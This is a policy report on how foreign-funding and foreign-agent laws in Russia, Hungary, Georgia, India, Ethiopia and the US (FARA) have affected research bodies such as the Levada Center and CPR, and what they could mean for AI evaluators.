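Foreign-funding laws let a government act against an organisation because of where its money comes from, without proving that it misused the money. Some require groups with foreign income to carry a public label and file reports. Others require a licence before a group can accept foreign money, or cap the foreign share of its budget. The cases closest to AI evaluation involve a pollster, a policy institute and an anti-corruption group, all of which publish measurements or research that officials may dislike.

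### Labels, licences and caps

Russia's law of July 2012 covered any Russian nonprofit that received foreign money, in any amount, and engaged in "political activity". According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Ecodefence and Others v. Russia* (2022), such an organisation had to register with the Justice Ministry as a foreign agent and put that label on everything it published. It also had to keep separate accounts for foreign money, report its spending every three months and pay for a yearly audit. Failing to register or to use the label carried a fine of 300,000 to 500,000 roubles, then roughly €7,500 to €12,500, and deliberately evading registration could mean up to two years in prison. A foreign agent that failed to file a report risked a fine of 100,000 to 300,000 roubles, compared with 3,000 to 5,000 for an ordinary Russian nonprofit.

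The government then widened the law. From June 2014 the ministry could list an organisation without its consent, and in June 2016 parliament added opinion polls and sociological research to the definition of political activity. Since 2022 any kind of foreign support has been enough for a listing, according to The Moscow Times (2025), which counted nearly 1,000 people, organisations and news outlets listed since the law began. Since September 2025 foreign agents have also been barred from educational work. The next month Vladimir Putin signed a law allowing prosecution after a single administrative violation, instead of two within a year (The Moscow Times, *Putin Signs Law Making It Easier to Prosecute ‘Foreign Agents’*, 2025). Under amendments the State Duma passed in June 2026, banks must give the ministry a foreign agent's account data within three days of a request, and anyone whose request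 to leave the register fails must wait a year before trying again (Meduza, 2026).

Hungary passed a narrower law in 2017, which Philea's *European Court declares that Hungary’s foreign-funding restrictions violate EU law* (2020) describes as the first restriction of its kind inside the European Union. A group that received more than 7.2 million forints (about €20,000) a year from abroad had to register and present itself publicly as foreign-funded. According to publicgoods.eu, it also had to publish the name, country and city of any donor who gave 500,000 forints or more. Groups that refused faced fines or dissolution. Parliament repealed the law in April 2021, after Hungary lost in the EU's highest court.

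In 2024 Georgia passed a law requiring nonprofits and media with more than 20 percent of their income from abroad to register as organisations pursuing the interests of a foreign power, with a fine of 25,000 lari, about $9,000, for refusing. In spring 2025 parliament added a second law, with prison terms of up to five years, which its backers presented as a translation of the US Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). Parliament also changed the law on grants to require foreign donors to get the government's approval before they give. In August 2025 a court froze the accounts of seven organisations that prosecutors accused of helping violent protesters. One of them, the International Society for Fair Elections and Democracy, is known for running parallel vote counts.

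India has required permission for foreign donations since 1976. Under the current Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act (FCRA) of 2010, a nonprofit must register with the home ministry and renew its registration every five years. The ministry can suspend a registration for 180 days and, since 2020, can extend the suspension by another 180. The 2020 amendments also stopped recipients from passing foreign money to other nonprofits and cut the share of it they may spend on administration from 50 percent to 20. Serious violations can lead to prison. Over roughly a decade the ministry has cancelled more than 20,000 registrations, many of them for missing paperwork.

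Under a 2009 Ethiopian law, an organisation that got more than 10 percent of its income from abroad could not work on human rights, gender equality, conflict resolution or the justice system. It could still run clinics or dig wells. The Ethiopian Human Rights Council chose to keep documenting abuses and closed nine of its 12 offices. A new government removed the cap in 2019, but the country's regulator suspended several rights groups for some months from late 2024.

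The laws would affect the same organisation very differently. The table shows what would happen to the invented evaluator if its home government passed each one. The evaluator gets $3 million, or 15 percent of its income, from the UK government.

| Law | Trigger | Effect on the invented evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Russia, 2012 | Any foreign money plus "political activity" | Keeps the $3 million but must carry the label |
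| Hungary, 2017 | About €20,000 a year from abroad | Must register and name the UK government as a donor |
| Georgia, 2024 | More than 20 percent of income from abroad | None |
| India, 2010 | Any foreign money | Loses all $3 million if the ministry suspends its licence |
| Ethiopia, 2009 | More than 10 percent from abroad, in restricted fields | Must give up about $1.1 million |

In the Ethiopian case, the evaluator could keep about $1.9 million from abroad if it had $17 million of domestic income. These losses are modest because the hypothetical evaluator is American and gets most of its money from the United States. An evaluator in another country that is funded mainly by American foundation grants would exceed all of these thresholds, and could have to close if its licence were suspended.

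### The Levada Center

The Levada Center, Russia's best-known independent pollster, got very little of its money from abroad. After prosecutors warned the center in 2013, its director, Lev Gudkov, put the foreign share at 1.5 to 3 percent of its yearly budget, according to IBTimes UK's *Russia's Only Independent Polling Agency Faces Closure under Foreign Agents Law*. The law set no minimum amount of foreign funding, so even that share was enough for it to apply.

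Justice Ministry inspectors examined the centre in August 2016, two months after parliament added polling to the definition of political activity. They recorded payments from Columbia University, the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Gallup and Ipsos MORI, among others. They cited focus groups on housing and the war in Syria, research into how ordinary people understand democracy, and remarks by Gudkov about corruption as evidence of political activity. The ministry listed the centre on 5 September 2016, soon after the centre published a poll unwelcome to the ruling party. The timing looks suspicious, although officials had already been pursuing the centre for three years.

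A Moscow court fined the pollster Levada 300,000 roubles, about $4,600, for failing to register voluntarily as a foreign agent, according to The Moscow Times' *Court Upholds Foreign Agent Status for Levada Center*. The centre challenged the listing as illegal and lost twice. The Moscow City Court's ruling in March 2017 ended the domestic case, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Independent Pollster's Status as a ‘Foreign Agent’ Is Final* (2017).

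Gudkov predicted the centre's "eventual closure and dissolution" in DW's *Russian research institute under threat*. Two American academics had done survey work with Levada that the ministry cited against it. They wrote in The Washington Post that the "foreign agent" label would probably put the centre out of business, because a pollster needs the trust of the people it questions and the label suggests a spy.

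Ten years later, Levada is still publishing, including on the war in Ukraine, the most sensitive subject in the country. Levada Center's *Конфликт с Украиной в ноябре 2026 года* (2026), released on 1 December, found that 68 percent of Russians wanted peace talks, the highest share Levada has recorded, while 25 percent wanted to keep fighting and 71 percent supported the armed forces' actions. A notice in capital letters above the findings identifies them as the work of a foreign agent.

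Gudkov said in 2016 that some regional authorities had already stopped working with the centre, and The Moscow Times (2016) reported that it would have to cut ties with all its foreign partners. The Moscow Times' *Independent Russian Pollster Self-Censors Ahead of Elections* (2018) reported that the centre stopped publishing election polls during the 2018 presidential campaign for fear of repercussions under the law. It continued to conduct the polls, according to RFE/RL. Chilling effects are rarely on record, but in this case the director told a newspaper what he was withholding and why. By October 2026 the centre was publishing about elections again. Levada Center's *Респонденты о выборах в Государственную думу* (2026) reports a survey on who had voted in September's parliamentary election and why.

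On 14 February 2025 the ministry listed Gudkov himself, by then the former director, as a foreign agent. According to OVD-Info, a Russian group that tracks political persecution, the official reasons included his opposition to the war and his work for a listed organisation.

Levada probably survived because nearly all its income was Russian, so it could give up foreign clients and still pay its interviewers. Officials may also find its numbers useful. In 2018 it won a presidential grant for research on palliative care. Other research bodies did worse. A centre in Saratov that studied social policy and gender had already closed by the time the ministry listed Levada, according to openDemocracy. International Memorial, which researched Soviet political repression, was ordered to liquidate in December 2021 for failing to put the label on its online publications.

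A listed organisation can also lose its suppliers. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: Russia* (2026) says that several commercial providers dropped Nasiliu.Net, a group that helped victims of domestic violence, in 2025 because of the "risks" of its status. Some of these providers had supported its emergency hotline. The group announced its closure that October. An evaluator that rents computing power and cloud storage has similar suppliers, and they would have their own reasons to avoid a listed customer.

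### The Centre for Policy Research

The Centre for Policy Research (CPR) in New Delhi, founded in 1973, had worked with Indian ministries and state governments for decades. It got most of its money from abroad. The government closed off both its foreign and domestic funding in less than a year.

Tax officials conducted what Indian law calls a survey of CPR in September 2022. That December they accused it of activities outside the purposes for which it was tax-exempt. According to Swarajya, a conservative magazine, one of these was its alleged involvement in the Hasdeo movement, a campaign against coal mining in a central Indian forest. In February 2023 the home ministry suspended CPR's FCRA licence, relying on the tax department's findings. The tax department withdrew CPR's tax exemption at the end of June.

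The suspension cut off 75 percent of CPR's receipts, according to Rajpurohit's *Layoffs, pay cuts* (2023). It also froze foreign donations that CPR already held, because a suspended organisation cannot spend them without the ministry's clearance (Scroll, *CPR says its operations have come to a ‘grinding halt’*). A financial reserve built from foreign grants would therefore have given CPR little protection. CPR asked for the release of 25 percent of its frozen funds.

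Rajpurohit's sources said that by July 2023 CPR had cut its staff by 75 percent and its researchers' pay by between 50 and 100 percent. A CPR official quoted in Newslaundry's *IT department cancels Centre for Policy Research’s tax exemption status* (2023) put the reduction at "more than half". CPR later said that at least 80 researchers and other employees had left. DW's *Is India stifling liberal think tanks?* reported that salaries went unpaid for six months and research stopped. Members of CPR's climate team founded a separate organisation, the Sustainable Futures Collaborative, and CPR continued on a much smaller scale.

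Indian courts acted faster than Russia's, but they could restore only part of what CPR had lost. The Delhi High Court stayed the withdrawal of CPR's tax exemption, reasoning that CPR could not accept domestic donations without it, according to Bar and Bench's *Delhi High Court stays IT department order cancelling tax exemption*. The Supreme Court refused to disturb the stay because it was only interim, The Wire's *Think Tank CPR* reported. In January 2024 the High Court also stayed similar orders against Oxfam India and CARE India, though on technical grounds, according to Global Voices (2025). None of these orders decided whether the tax department had been right.

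The stay did not cover CPR's foreign-funding licence, which the home ministry cancelled on 10 January 2024. The Federal's *Govt cancels FCRA registration of Centre for Policy Research* reported the official allegation that CPR had misused foreign funds to harm India's economic interests and to aid protests and lawsuits against development projects. CPR called the decision "incomprehensible and disproportionate". It said in a statement that the ministry's reasons included CPR's publication of policy reports on its website, which the ministry treated as current affairs programming.

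If that description is accurate, the ministry stretched FCRA's ban on foreign money for current affairs media to cover an institute's research output. Evaluators should find this the most worrying detail in the case, because they too publish most of their findings on their own websites. The accusation about protests is different, because a government may legitimately ask whether a charity used a research grant for campaigning. No court has yet ruled publicly on whether CPR did.

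CPR, which got 75 percent of its money from abroad, lost most of its staff within months. Levada got at most 3 percent from abroad and is still publishing a decade later. Two cases cannot establish a rule, and they faced different laws, but the share of foreign funding seems to explain more of the outcome than either organisation's reputation or the strength of its legal arguments.

### Transparency International Hungary

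Transparency International is best known for the Corruption Perceptions Index, which scores countries on how corrupt experts and businesspeople think their public sectors are. Hungary scored 41 out of 100 on the 2024 index, the lowest in the European Union. The organisation's Hungarian chapter publishes the result locally and investigates public spending.

Hungary's 2017 foreign-funding law was no longer in force when the country's Sovereignty Protection Office opened investigations into Transparency International Hungary and the investigative news site Átlátszó in June 2024. Parliament had created the office in December 2023 to look into foreign influence on public life. The office could demand information and publish accusations, but it could not fine anyone or close an organisation. Transparency International Hungary filed a constitutional complaint, which the Constitutional Court rejected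 in November 2024. By then the European Commission had taken Hungary to the EU's Court of Justice over the office.

A May 2025 bill would have let the government list organisations that used foreign money to influence public life. A listed group would have needed official permission to receive foreign support, and would have faced fines of 25 times any sum it accepted without it. The governing party postponed the vote that June, and parliament had not passed the bill by the end of the year.

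Transparency International's Hungarian chapter kept working while it spent time and money on its defence, and no Hungarian authority cut off its funds. Pressure on the chapter could not have changed Hungary's score in the Corruption Perceptions Index, because staff at the organisation's Berlin secretariat compile it. An evaluator that runs its tests in several countries would have some of the same protection.

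### The governments' case and the courts' answers

Russia defended its law before the European Court of Human Rights on grounds of transparency and security, arguing that foreigners were paying for political work and the public should know. It denied that "foreign agent" carried any stigma and pointed to FARA as an essentially similar law. Hungary's justice minister, Judit Varga, made the transparency argument more persuasively in 2020. She said that the public can legitimately expect to know who funds nonprofits, and that the EU itself keeps records of organisations that try to influence its decisions (Hungarian government (2020)).

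This argument is partly sound, since readers of an evaluation have good reason to ask who paid for it. Both European courts accepted transparency as a legitimate aim but objected to the laws' assumptions about foreign money and the extent of their requirements.

The Grand Chamber of the EU's Court of Justice upheld the European Commission's complaint in *Commission v. Hungary* (case C-78/18) on 18 June 2020, according to the court's press release, *The restrictions imposed by Hungary on the financing of civil organisations* (2020). The court held that Hungary could not presume that every foreign donation, and every group that accepts one, threatens the state's interests. It found that a threshold of 7.2 million forints was far too low to identify a serious threat, and that compulsory registration under a suspicious-sounding name would create mistrust and deter donors. The court based its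 decision on the free movement of capital as well as the rights to privacy and association, so a donor in one EU country can rely on the ruling when it funds an evaluator in another.

On 14 June 2022, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Ecodefence* on complaints about Russia's foreign-agent law from 73 Russian organisations and directors. It found that nobody could have predicted how officials would apply the law. They had treated a refund from an Oslo hotel as foreign funding, and handing out free condoms and syringes as political activity. The law formally exempted science, but the exemption had not protected research.

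The judges then considered the word "agent", which normally means someone who acts for another. Yet Russian officials never had to show that a donor controlled the organisation, and the organisation could not escape the label by proving its independence. A Russian legal institute that intervened in the case pointed out that FARA, by contrast, requires an agency relationship. Russia had claimed that its term was neutral, but a December 2016 survey found that 60 percent of Russians had negative associations with it and 3 percent had positive ones.

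The court also saw no need for the extra paperwork. Since 2006, every Russian nonprofit had been required to publish a yearly report naming its foreign funding sources. The 2012 law mainly made foreign agents report the same information up to four times as often. The same legal institute estimated the extra cost at 273,000 roubles a year per organisation, a serious expense only for small ones.

Russia argued that groups could always turn to domestic funds, but the court called this a "false alternative" because the main domestic source was the state. It added that having a variety of funders may make a watchdog more independent. This is a useful reply to anyone who treats an evaluator's foreign grants as evidence against its independence. However, the judges said that foreign money in elections or political movements may justify stricter rules.

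In *Case of Kobaliya and Others v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights also ruled on Russia's later, harsher versions of the law. The 107 applicants included media outlets and individual journalists (Voorhoof (2025), in *European Court of Human Rights*). This time, according to Strasbourg Observers (2025), the judges treated the label as forced speech because the state was making people publish a misleading statement about themselves under threat of punishment.

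The first organisations complained to the European Court of Human Rights in 2013 and waited nine years for a ruling, which the International Bar Association's *Russia* calls "too late" in its title. The court awarded Levada €17,290 in damages and costs almost six years after the ministry listed it. By then the Council of Europe, to which the court belongs, had expelled Russia, and Moscow dismissed the judgment, according to DW's *European court rules against Russia's foreign agent law* (2022).

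By July 2015, the Council of Europe's human rights commissioner had counted at least 121 Russian court decisions that upheld the authorities' use of the law and 28 in the organisations' favour.

Hungary eventually complied because EU membership gave the Commission ways to force it to. The law was still in force in September 2020, as the environmental lawyer Kiss (2020) complained, and parliament did not repeal it until ten months after the judgment. By then it had been in force for almost four years, longer than most evaluators could pay their staff without new funding.

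### What the cross-country studies found

Individual cases attract attention because they are dramatic, so they may exaggerate the laws' usual effects. Political scientists have tried to correct for this by comparing many countries.

*Hands Off My Regime!* (Dupuy, Ron and Prakash, 2016) examines why governments restrict foreign aid to nonprofits. Of the 153 low- and middle-income countries it covers, 39 adopted restrictive laws between 1993 and 2012. The researchers estimated that a roughly 2.7-fold increase in foreign aid (one unit on a logarithmic scale) raised the annual chance of adoption by 6.7 percent, or by 11 percent when the aid coincided with a competitive election. They conclude that leaders who have just survived a close contest see foreign-funded groups as allies of the opposition. The study does not examine what happens to the groups after the laws pass.

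*Who survived?* (2015), by the same three authors, looked at nonprofits in Ethiopia after the 2009 cap on foreign funding. Most local human rights groups had disappeared, and the survivors had rebranded themselves or moved out of the forbidden fields. Most "briefcase" nonprofits, which existed largely on paper to collect grants, had also gone, which gives some support to the Ethiopian government's claim that the sector needed cleaning up. The rebranded groups are the relevant comparison for AI evaluators. Anyone counting only closures would have recorded them as survivors, although they had given up the work the government disliked.

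In a later study, *Do Donors Reduce Bilateral Aid to Countries With Restrictive NGO Laws?* (2018), Dupuy and Prakash followed 134 aid recipients over the same two decades. They found that adopting a restrictive law was associated with a 32 percent fall in government-to-government aid in later years. Because the figure covers aid to whole countries, it is little guide to how much any one organisation lost. Donors may also have cut some of the aid for other reasons, such as rigged elections, which statistical controls only partly capture.

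More than 130 states have repressed nonprofits in some way over three decades, according to Suparna Chaudhry's *The Assault on Civil Society* (2022). Using data from 1990 to 2013, she found that governments tend to use violence against immediate threats, such as protests, and laws and other administrative measures against longer-term threats, such as groups that might influence elections. Administrative measures are less risky for a government because they look lawful and are less likely to provoke more protest. An evaluator whose findings could embarrass a government over several years is closer to a longer-term threat than an immediate one.

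*NGO Repression as a Predictor of Worsening Human Rights Abuses* (2022), by Chaudhry and Andrew Heiss, also tested whether the laws predict later abuses. The existence of a restrictive law added almost nothing to predictions, but actual repression of civil society did predict later abuses. Someone assessing an evaluator's exposure would therefore learn more from how officials have used a law, and against whom, than from its wording.

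None of these studies separates research bodies from charities that run clinics or organise protests, so they don't show whether a reputation for neutral measurement helps. Their main data also end by 2013, before India's 2020 amendments, the Hungarian and Georgian laws and most of Russia's expansions of its law. Governments that pass such laws are often already hostile to critics, so it is hard to separate the effect of the law from the effect of the government.

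## The US foreign-agent law applied to AI groups

The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) of 1938, which Russia and Georgia both invoked to justify their own laws, requires an American organisation to register if it acts for a foreigner, does so through activities the law covers, and falls outside the law's exemptions. Accepting foreign money is not enough on its own. Since 2024, members of Congress have asked the Justice Department several times to look into FARA violations in debates about AI, and one senator named a British AI safety research institute. As of early December 2026, the department had not publicly charged or sued any AI safety group or evaluator under the law.

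### What makes an organisation a foreign agent

FARA, which Congress passed out of concern about Nazi propaganda, calls the foreign party an agent acts for a "foreign principal". Caplin & Drysdale's *Your Guide to Foreign Agents Registration Act Rules* lists foreign governments and political parties first in the definition, and Wiley's *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* (2026) explains that foreign companies and private individuals also count. The UK's AI Security Institute is therefore a foreign principal, and so is a Canadian university or a philanthropist living in Zurich. The term does not imply wrongdoing, and the duty to register falls on the agent.

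An agent is someone who acts "at the order, request, or under the direction or control" of a foreign principal. The agent need not be paid, as King & Spalding's *Foreign Agents Registration Act Enforcement in the Twenty-First Century* points out. "Request" is the loosest word in the definition. In a 1982 ruling on an Irish-American fundraising group, a federal appeals court interpreted it as something between a command and a plea. A suggestion the recipient is free to ignore probably doesn't qualify, but following a specific course of action set out by the foreign principal may.

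The definition also covers people who act at the request of an intermediary, if a foreign principal finances or supervises any of the intermediary's activities "in whole or in major part". This clause can turn the intermediary's lobbyist into a foreign agent, but it does not turn every organisation with a large foreign grant into one. The foreign share of the intermediary's total income does not determine whether the clause applies, because a foreign ministry that supplies 5 percent of an organisation's budget may still pay for all of one project.

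Agents have to register only if, in the United States, they represent the foreign principal before the government, raise or hand out money for it, act as its publicist or political consultant, or engage in "political activities" for it. Political activities include anything a person does with the intent to influence American officials, or any part of the public, on US policy. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities does not fit any of these categories. A paper urging Congress to require such tests is political activity, but FARA covers it only if the organisation publishes it for a foreign principal.

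The exemption for academic and scientific work looks most useful to an evaluator among those listed in the Department of Justice's *FARA Index and Act*. It applies to people who engage only in such work. The department advised in June 2023 that a person who engages in any political activity loses it, according to a letter by Senator Ted Cruz published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). An evaluator that ran tests for a foreign institute and also lobbied for the institute could not rely on the exemption.

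Another exemption covers private, nonpolitical commerce and other activities that do not mainly serve a foreign interest. Officials said in 2023 that these other activities must benefit a domestic interest, according to Arnold & Porter's *The FARA Bar Meets for ACI's 7th National Forum on FARA* (2025), but that reading had not become law. The Justice Department proposed new regulations at the start of 2025. Jenner & Block's *Bondi DOJ Pivots on Approach to National Security Enforcement* predicted that they would narrow the commercial exemptions and greatly expand enforcement. By August 2026 the department seemed to have changed direction. Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026) reported that it now emphasised wider exemptions and lighter compliance, though it had not yet published the final rule.

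People who lobby for a foreign company or a private foreign institute can usually avoid FARA by registering under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, which requires much less. They can't do this if a foreign government or political party is the main beneficiary of the work.

### Duties and penalties

A registered agent files a public statement under oath, with copies of its agreements with the principal and an account of the money it receives and spends, and updates it every six months. According to King & Spalding, the agent must also put a disclosure notice on informational materials it distributes for the principal and file those materials with the attorney general within 48 hours. The American notice is narrower than Russia's blanket label. Still, an evaluator that registered for one client would have to make public an agreement it might have promised to keep confidential, and its critics could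 truthfully call it a registered foreign agent.

Wilfully failing to register can bring up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. The attorney general can also ask a court to order compliance. Prosecutors have a second statute, section 951 of the federal criminal code, which covers agents of foreign governments. Wiley says section 951 cases generally involve clandestine conduct, information gathering or buying technology for a foreign state.

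| | FARA | Section 951 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign side | Any government, party, organisation or person abroad | Governments and their officials |
| Link required | Order, request, direction or control | Agreement to work under direction or control |
| Activities covered | Political and related work listed in the law | Any act except a lawful commercial transaction and a few others |
| How to comply | Register and file public reports | Notify the attorney general; FARA registration is enough |
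| Proof of wilfulness | Needed for a criminal conviction | Not needed |
| Longest prison term | 5 years | 10 years |

News reports often confuse FARA with section 951, as Caplin & Drysdale notes. The Militant's *US court upholds ‘Foreign Agents Registration’ law conviction* (2026), for example, describes a section 951 case as a FARA case. In that case, a federal appeals court on 5 August 2026 upheld the convictions of four activists, including the chairman of the African People's Socialist Party, for conspiring to act as Russian agents. The jury had acquitted the party's leaders of actually acting as agents. The four each received three years' probation and 300 hours of community service. These defendants ran political groups, so watchdogs cannot assume that section 951 will never be used against watchdogs, even though it may be used mainly against spies.

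### From the Peace Information Center to the 2025 memo

In 1951 a grand jury indicted the Peace Information Center and five of its officers for failing to register under FARA. The Center, chaired by the author W.E.B. Du Bois, campaigned for a ban on nuclear weapons. In *United States v. Peace Information Center* (1951), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected a constitutional challenge to the charges. Another judge acquitted the defendants later that year because prosecutors had not proved that the Center acted for a foreign organisation. The case is relevant to groups that campaign about dangerous technologies because FARA's agency requirement protected the defendants from conviction, but the Center had already closed by the time they were acquitted.

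Prosecutors then almost stopped using the law, bringing only seven criminal cases from 1966 to 2016 (Hickey, *Deputy Assistant Attorney General National Security Division Adam Hickey Delivers Remarks*). Enforcement later rose sharply, and in 2024 a grand jury indicted Sue Mi Terry, a policy researcher and former CIA and White House official. Prosecutors alleged that for more than a decade she gave South Korean intelligence officers information, access and advocacy in return for handbags, expensive meals and thousands of dollars for her think tank's policy work (Mayer Brown, 2024). The Justice Department has since deferred the prosecution (Caplin & Drysdale). South Korea is an American ally, so an evaluator should not assume that prosecutors will overlook undisclosed work for a friendly government.

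On 5 February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi limited criminal charges under both FARA and section 951. Saul Ewing's *The Foreign Agents Registration Act* quotes her memorandum as reserving them for conduct "similar to more traditional espionage by foreign government actors". She told the Justice Department's FARA unit to focus on civil enforcement, regulations and guidance. The memo should reassure evaluators, since openly publishing test results is nothing like espionage. But it is only a policy, and an attorney general can withdraw it quickly.

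The White House changed the emphasis that September with NSPM-7, a presidential memorandum on domestic terrorism that also tells agencies to investigate FARA violations by nonprofits. Its targets, as quoted in Caplin & Drysdale's *FARA Enforcement Update 2025*, include groups with "close ties to foreign governments, agents, citizens, foundations, or influence networks". Nearly every evaluator with a British or European partner fits that description, although the ties themselves are not violations.

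So far, prosecutions have not followed the new emphasis. Mayer Brown's *FARA Enforcement in 2025* (2026) found that most of that year's public enforcement continued cases from before the administration took office. In May 2026 a jury convicted former congressman David Rivera, who prosecutors said had received millions of dollars for secretly lobbying on behalf of Venezuelan interests (Holtzman Vogel, *DOJ Tightens FARA Enforcement*). No AI evaluator is known to have received similar funding.

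If the department took an interest in an evaluator, it would more likely begin with a letter than an indictment. It sometimes sends a "determination letter" telling an organisation that it must register. Caplin & Drysdale describe one that gave AJ+, an affiliate of the broadcaster Al Jazeera, 30 days to comply. AJ+ did not register, and the department did not sue. A small research organisation might find such a letter harder to ignore, since its funders and the AI companies it works with would soon ask about it.

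### The requests from Congress

Members of Congress have used FARA letters for years to draw attention to groups they distrust. ICNL's *FARA Congressional Investigations Impacting Nonprofits* lists dozens sent since 2018, about targets including the Brookings Institution, a Saudi golf league and Students for Justice in Palestine. Most come from Republicans, but Democrats have sent some. The letters are easy to send, and the Justice Department does not have to act on them.

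Cruz's letter of 21 November 2024 came closest to AI evaluation. Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, asked whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit, had registered as a foreign agent. That week the Centre was co-hosting a conference in San Francisco with the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Cruz also listed the Centre's comments on federal AI policy, its appearance at a Senate forum and its staff's lobbying in Washington. He asserted that it was engaged in political activities and should register.

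Parts of Cruz's argument are sound. The Centre is a foreign organisation, so staff who lobby in Washington at its direction could be its agents, and the academic exemption would not cover them. But Cruz argued that the Centre itself had to register, and he never identified anyone who had directed it. He cited research collaborations with the British institute and a shared conference, neither of which shows that the British government asked the Centre to influence American policy. He also merged the two parts of the agency definition, which makes foreign financing look sufficient by itself. He discussed only the academic exemption before declaring that none applied, but the law has a separate exemption for registered lobbyists for a private foreign institute.

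The Centre acknowledged the request at the time, and no enforcement action against it has become public. Still, everything Cruz listed is routine for evaluators with policy staff. Many comment on federal guidance and take part in conferences with foreign institutes.

In June 2026 the Republican leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, headed by Brett Guthrie, asked the FBI director and the White House for a briefing on foreign campaigns to block American data centres. Days later Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Intelligence Committee, asked the Justice Department for a full investigation. Both letters appear in *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”* (Klippenstein, 2026).

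On 21 July six House Republicans, led by Lance Gooden of Texas, sent the department a broader request (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026). They asked it to investigate nonprofits that violate disclosure laws, and asked whether any organisation that lobbies or campaigns publicly on "AI infrastructure or export controls" should register. Export controls matter to AI safety groups, many of which have views on who should be able to buy advanced chips. The letter names no safety group or evaluator. Gooden made a similar request about environmental groups in 2020, according to ICNL.

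Much of the evidence in these letters comes from the Bitcoin Policy Institute. Gooden takes the three main concerns in his letter from the Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026) and cites a second Institute report from June. Cotton complains, in nearly the Institute's own words, that nobody in the network it describes has faced a FARA charge. The number of letters is therefore a poor measure of how much independent evidence exists.

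### The September 2026 notice and the president's posts

On 14 September 2026 President Trump wrote that "a SICK conspiracy" was under way against AI and data centres and that only China was happy about it. He warned "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers" to beware. In another post he described opponents of data centres and people who say AI will destroy the world as revolutionaries for an evil cause. That post went further than the congressional letters because it attacked a belief about AI risk that some safety researchers hold. A few days later he said the government would use its existing criminal and civil justice system to look for "BAD".

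The Justice Department published its notice on 16 September, between those posts. It reminded the public that FARA and section 951 impose duties on people who act in the United States as agents of a foreign principal or government. According to the passage Wiley quotes, these duties help stop foreign governments from using undisclosed agents and covert funding "to illegally influence public debate". The department warned citizens and noncitizens that anyone acting "as an agent of any foreign power" in "any public activity", including demonstrations meant to further that power's goals, must register or face up to five years in prison. Hampton (2026), in *Trump brands AI skeptics 'traitors' as his DOJ threatens prison*, reports that the notice named nobody, did not mention AI or data centres, and said the department protects people's First Amendment right to express opinions.

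Klippenstein reads the notice as a declaration of war on AI's opponents. The timing gives him some reason for suspicion. But he says the department is telling anyone who publicly furthers a foreign power's goals to notify the government, which leaves out the words "as an agent". Under both the notice and the statute, a person who opposes a data centre for their own reasons does not have to register, even if the Chinese government welcomes their opposition. The notice's mention of demonstrations could also refer to protests unrelated to AI. Earlier in 2026, two senators had asked the department to investigate foreign support for protests against immigration enforcement, and both of their letters mentioned FARA.

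The notice's phrase "any public activity" is broader than FARA's list of activities. A lawyer would quickly correct this, but a nervous volunteer or a cautious foundation might not consult one. *What's Behind the Justice Department's FARA Announcement?* (Aaron and Hickey, 2026) called the announcement "unusual", and Wiley thought it might signal more enforcement. No public case against an AI group had followed by early December.

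### The evidence of foreign influence

A foreign government that wanted to slow American AI would have good reason to fund Americans who already wanted to slow it. It would not need to persuade them, and they might not know where the money came from. Evaluators could also be attractive targets, since a bad test result can delay a product or support a new regulation. Disclosure laws are meant to address this kind of foreign influence.

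There is solid evidence that Chinese operators have tried to enter the debate. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI banned. One probably belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company working for provincial governments. Its members posed as Americans and asked ChatGPT for comments and comic strips blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. Fake accounts then posted these on X beside links to genuine news stories. The second group criticised US tariffs and technology policy. Related accounts spread false claims that ChatGPT users' data had leaked.

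Neither campaign had much effect. OpenAI placed both in the lowest category of a scale that measures how far an operation spreads, and most posts drew little or no engagement. OpenAI needs data centres and was itself a target, so it had an interest in overstating the campaigns' impact, which makes its finding of almost no impact more credible. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China, condemned the campaign but said that there were "legitimate questions about data centers" (*Moolenaar*, 2026). OpenAI's report does not connect the operators to any American safety group or evaluator.

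The Bitcoin Policy Institute, which campaigns for American computing infrastructure, makes a more ambitious case. It cites Chinese and Russian state media, which have openly criticised American data centres, and nonprofits funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman living in Shanghai who reportedly gave about $278 million to six US groups between 2017 and 2023. The Institute documents that these groups repeat Chinese positions on chip export controls and publish each other's work. Federal investigators have taken an interest in the network. But similar arguments, or two sister outlets publishing on the same day, do not prove that Beijing gave instructions. The Institute reported in May that nobody in the network had faced a FARA charge.

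The Institute's last argument concerns European philanthropists. It cites a finding that 12 American organisations opposing data centres have received more than $39 million from foreign donors, mainly Swiss, British and Danish. Its clearest example is a $1,255,000 grant in 2024 from the Wyss Foundation, which a Swiss billionaire founded, to the charitable arm of Americans for Financial Reform. Americans for Financial Reform was one of more than 230 groups that signed a letter in December 2025 calling for a moratorium on new data centres. The Institute cites no request from the donor that connects the grant to the letter.

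The Bitcoin Policy Institute comes close to discussing the AI safety field in two passages. The first concerns a panel on "the existential threat of AI" that Senator Bernie Sanders held in April 2026. Two of its four speakers had Chinese government affiliations, and one of them heads a Beijing institute for AI safety. The panel shows that Chinese officials can find an American audience for their views on AI risk, but Sanders invited the two speakers openly, and the Bitcoin Policy Institute offers no evidence that an American safety group was acting for them. The second passage concerns guides to opposing data centres from the AI Now Institute, a watchdog, and MediaJustice. In this case, the Bitcoin Policy Institute concedes that "the intellectual layer is domestic". Its account of the three channels of influence names no AI evaluators.

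Little foreign influence is needed to explain Americans' opposition to data centres. A Gallup survey that Hampton cites found that 71 percent of Americans, and 63 percent of Republicans, opposed having a data centre in their area. Kevin O'Leary, an investor, accused opponents of his planned data centre in Utah of taking Chinese money but later conceded that he had "no evidence". Two groups he named have sued him for defamation.

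The documented foreign government ties of evaluators and safety groups, such as METR's and Apollo's, are with the UK and the EU. These are open relationships with friendly governments, and none of the congressional requests shows that either government told an evaluator what to say in Washington. A FARA inquiry would still examine these ties first.

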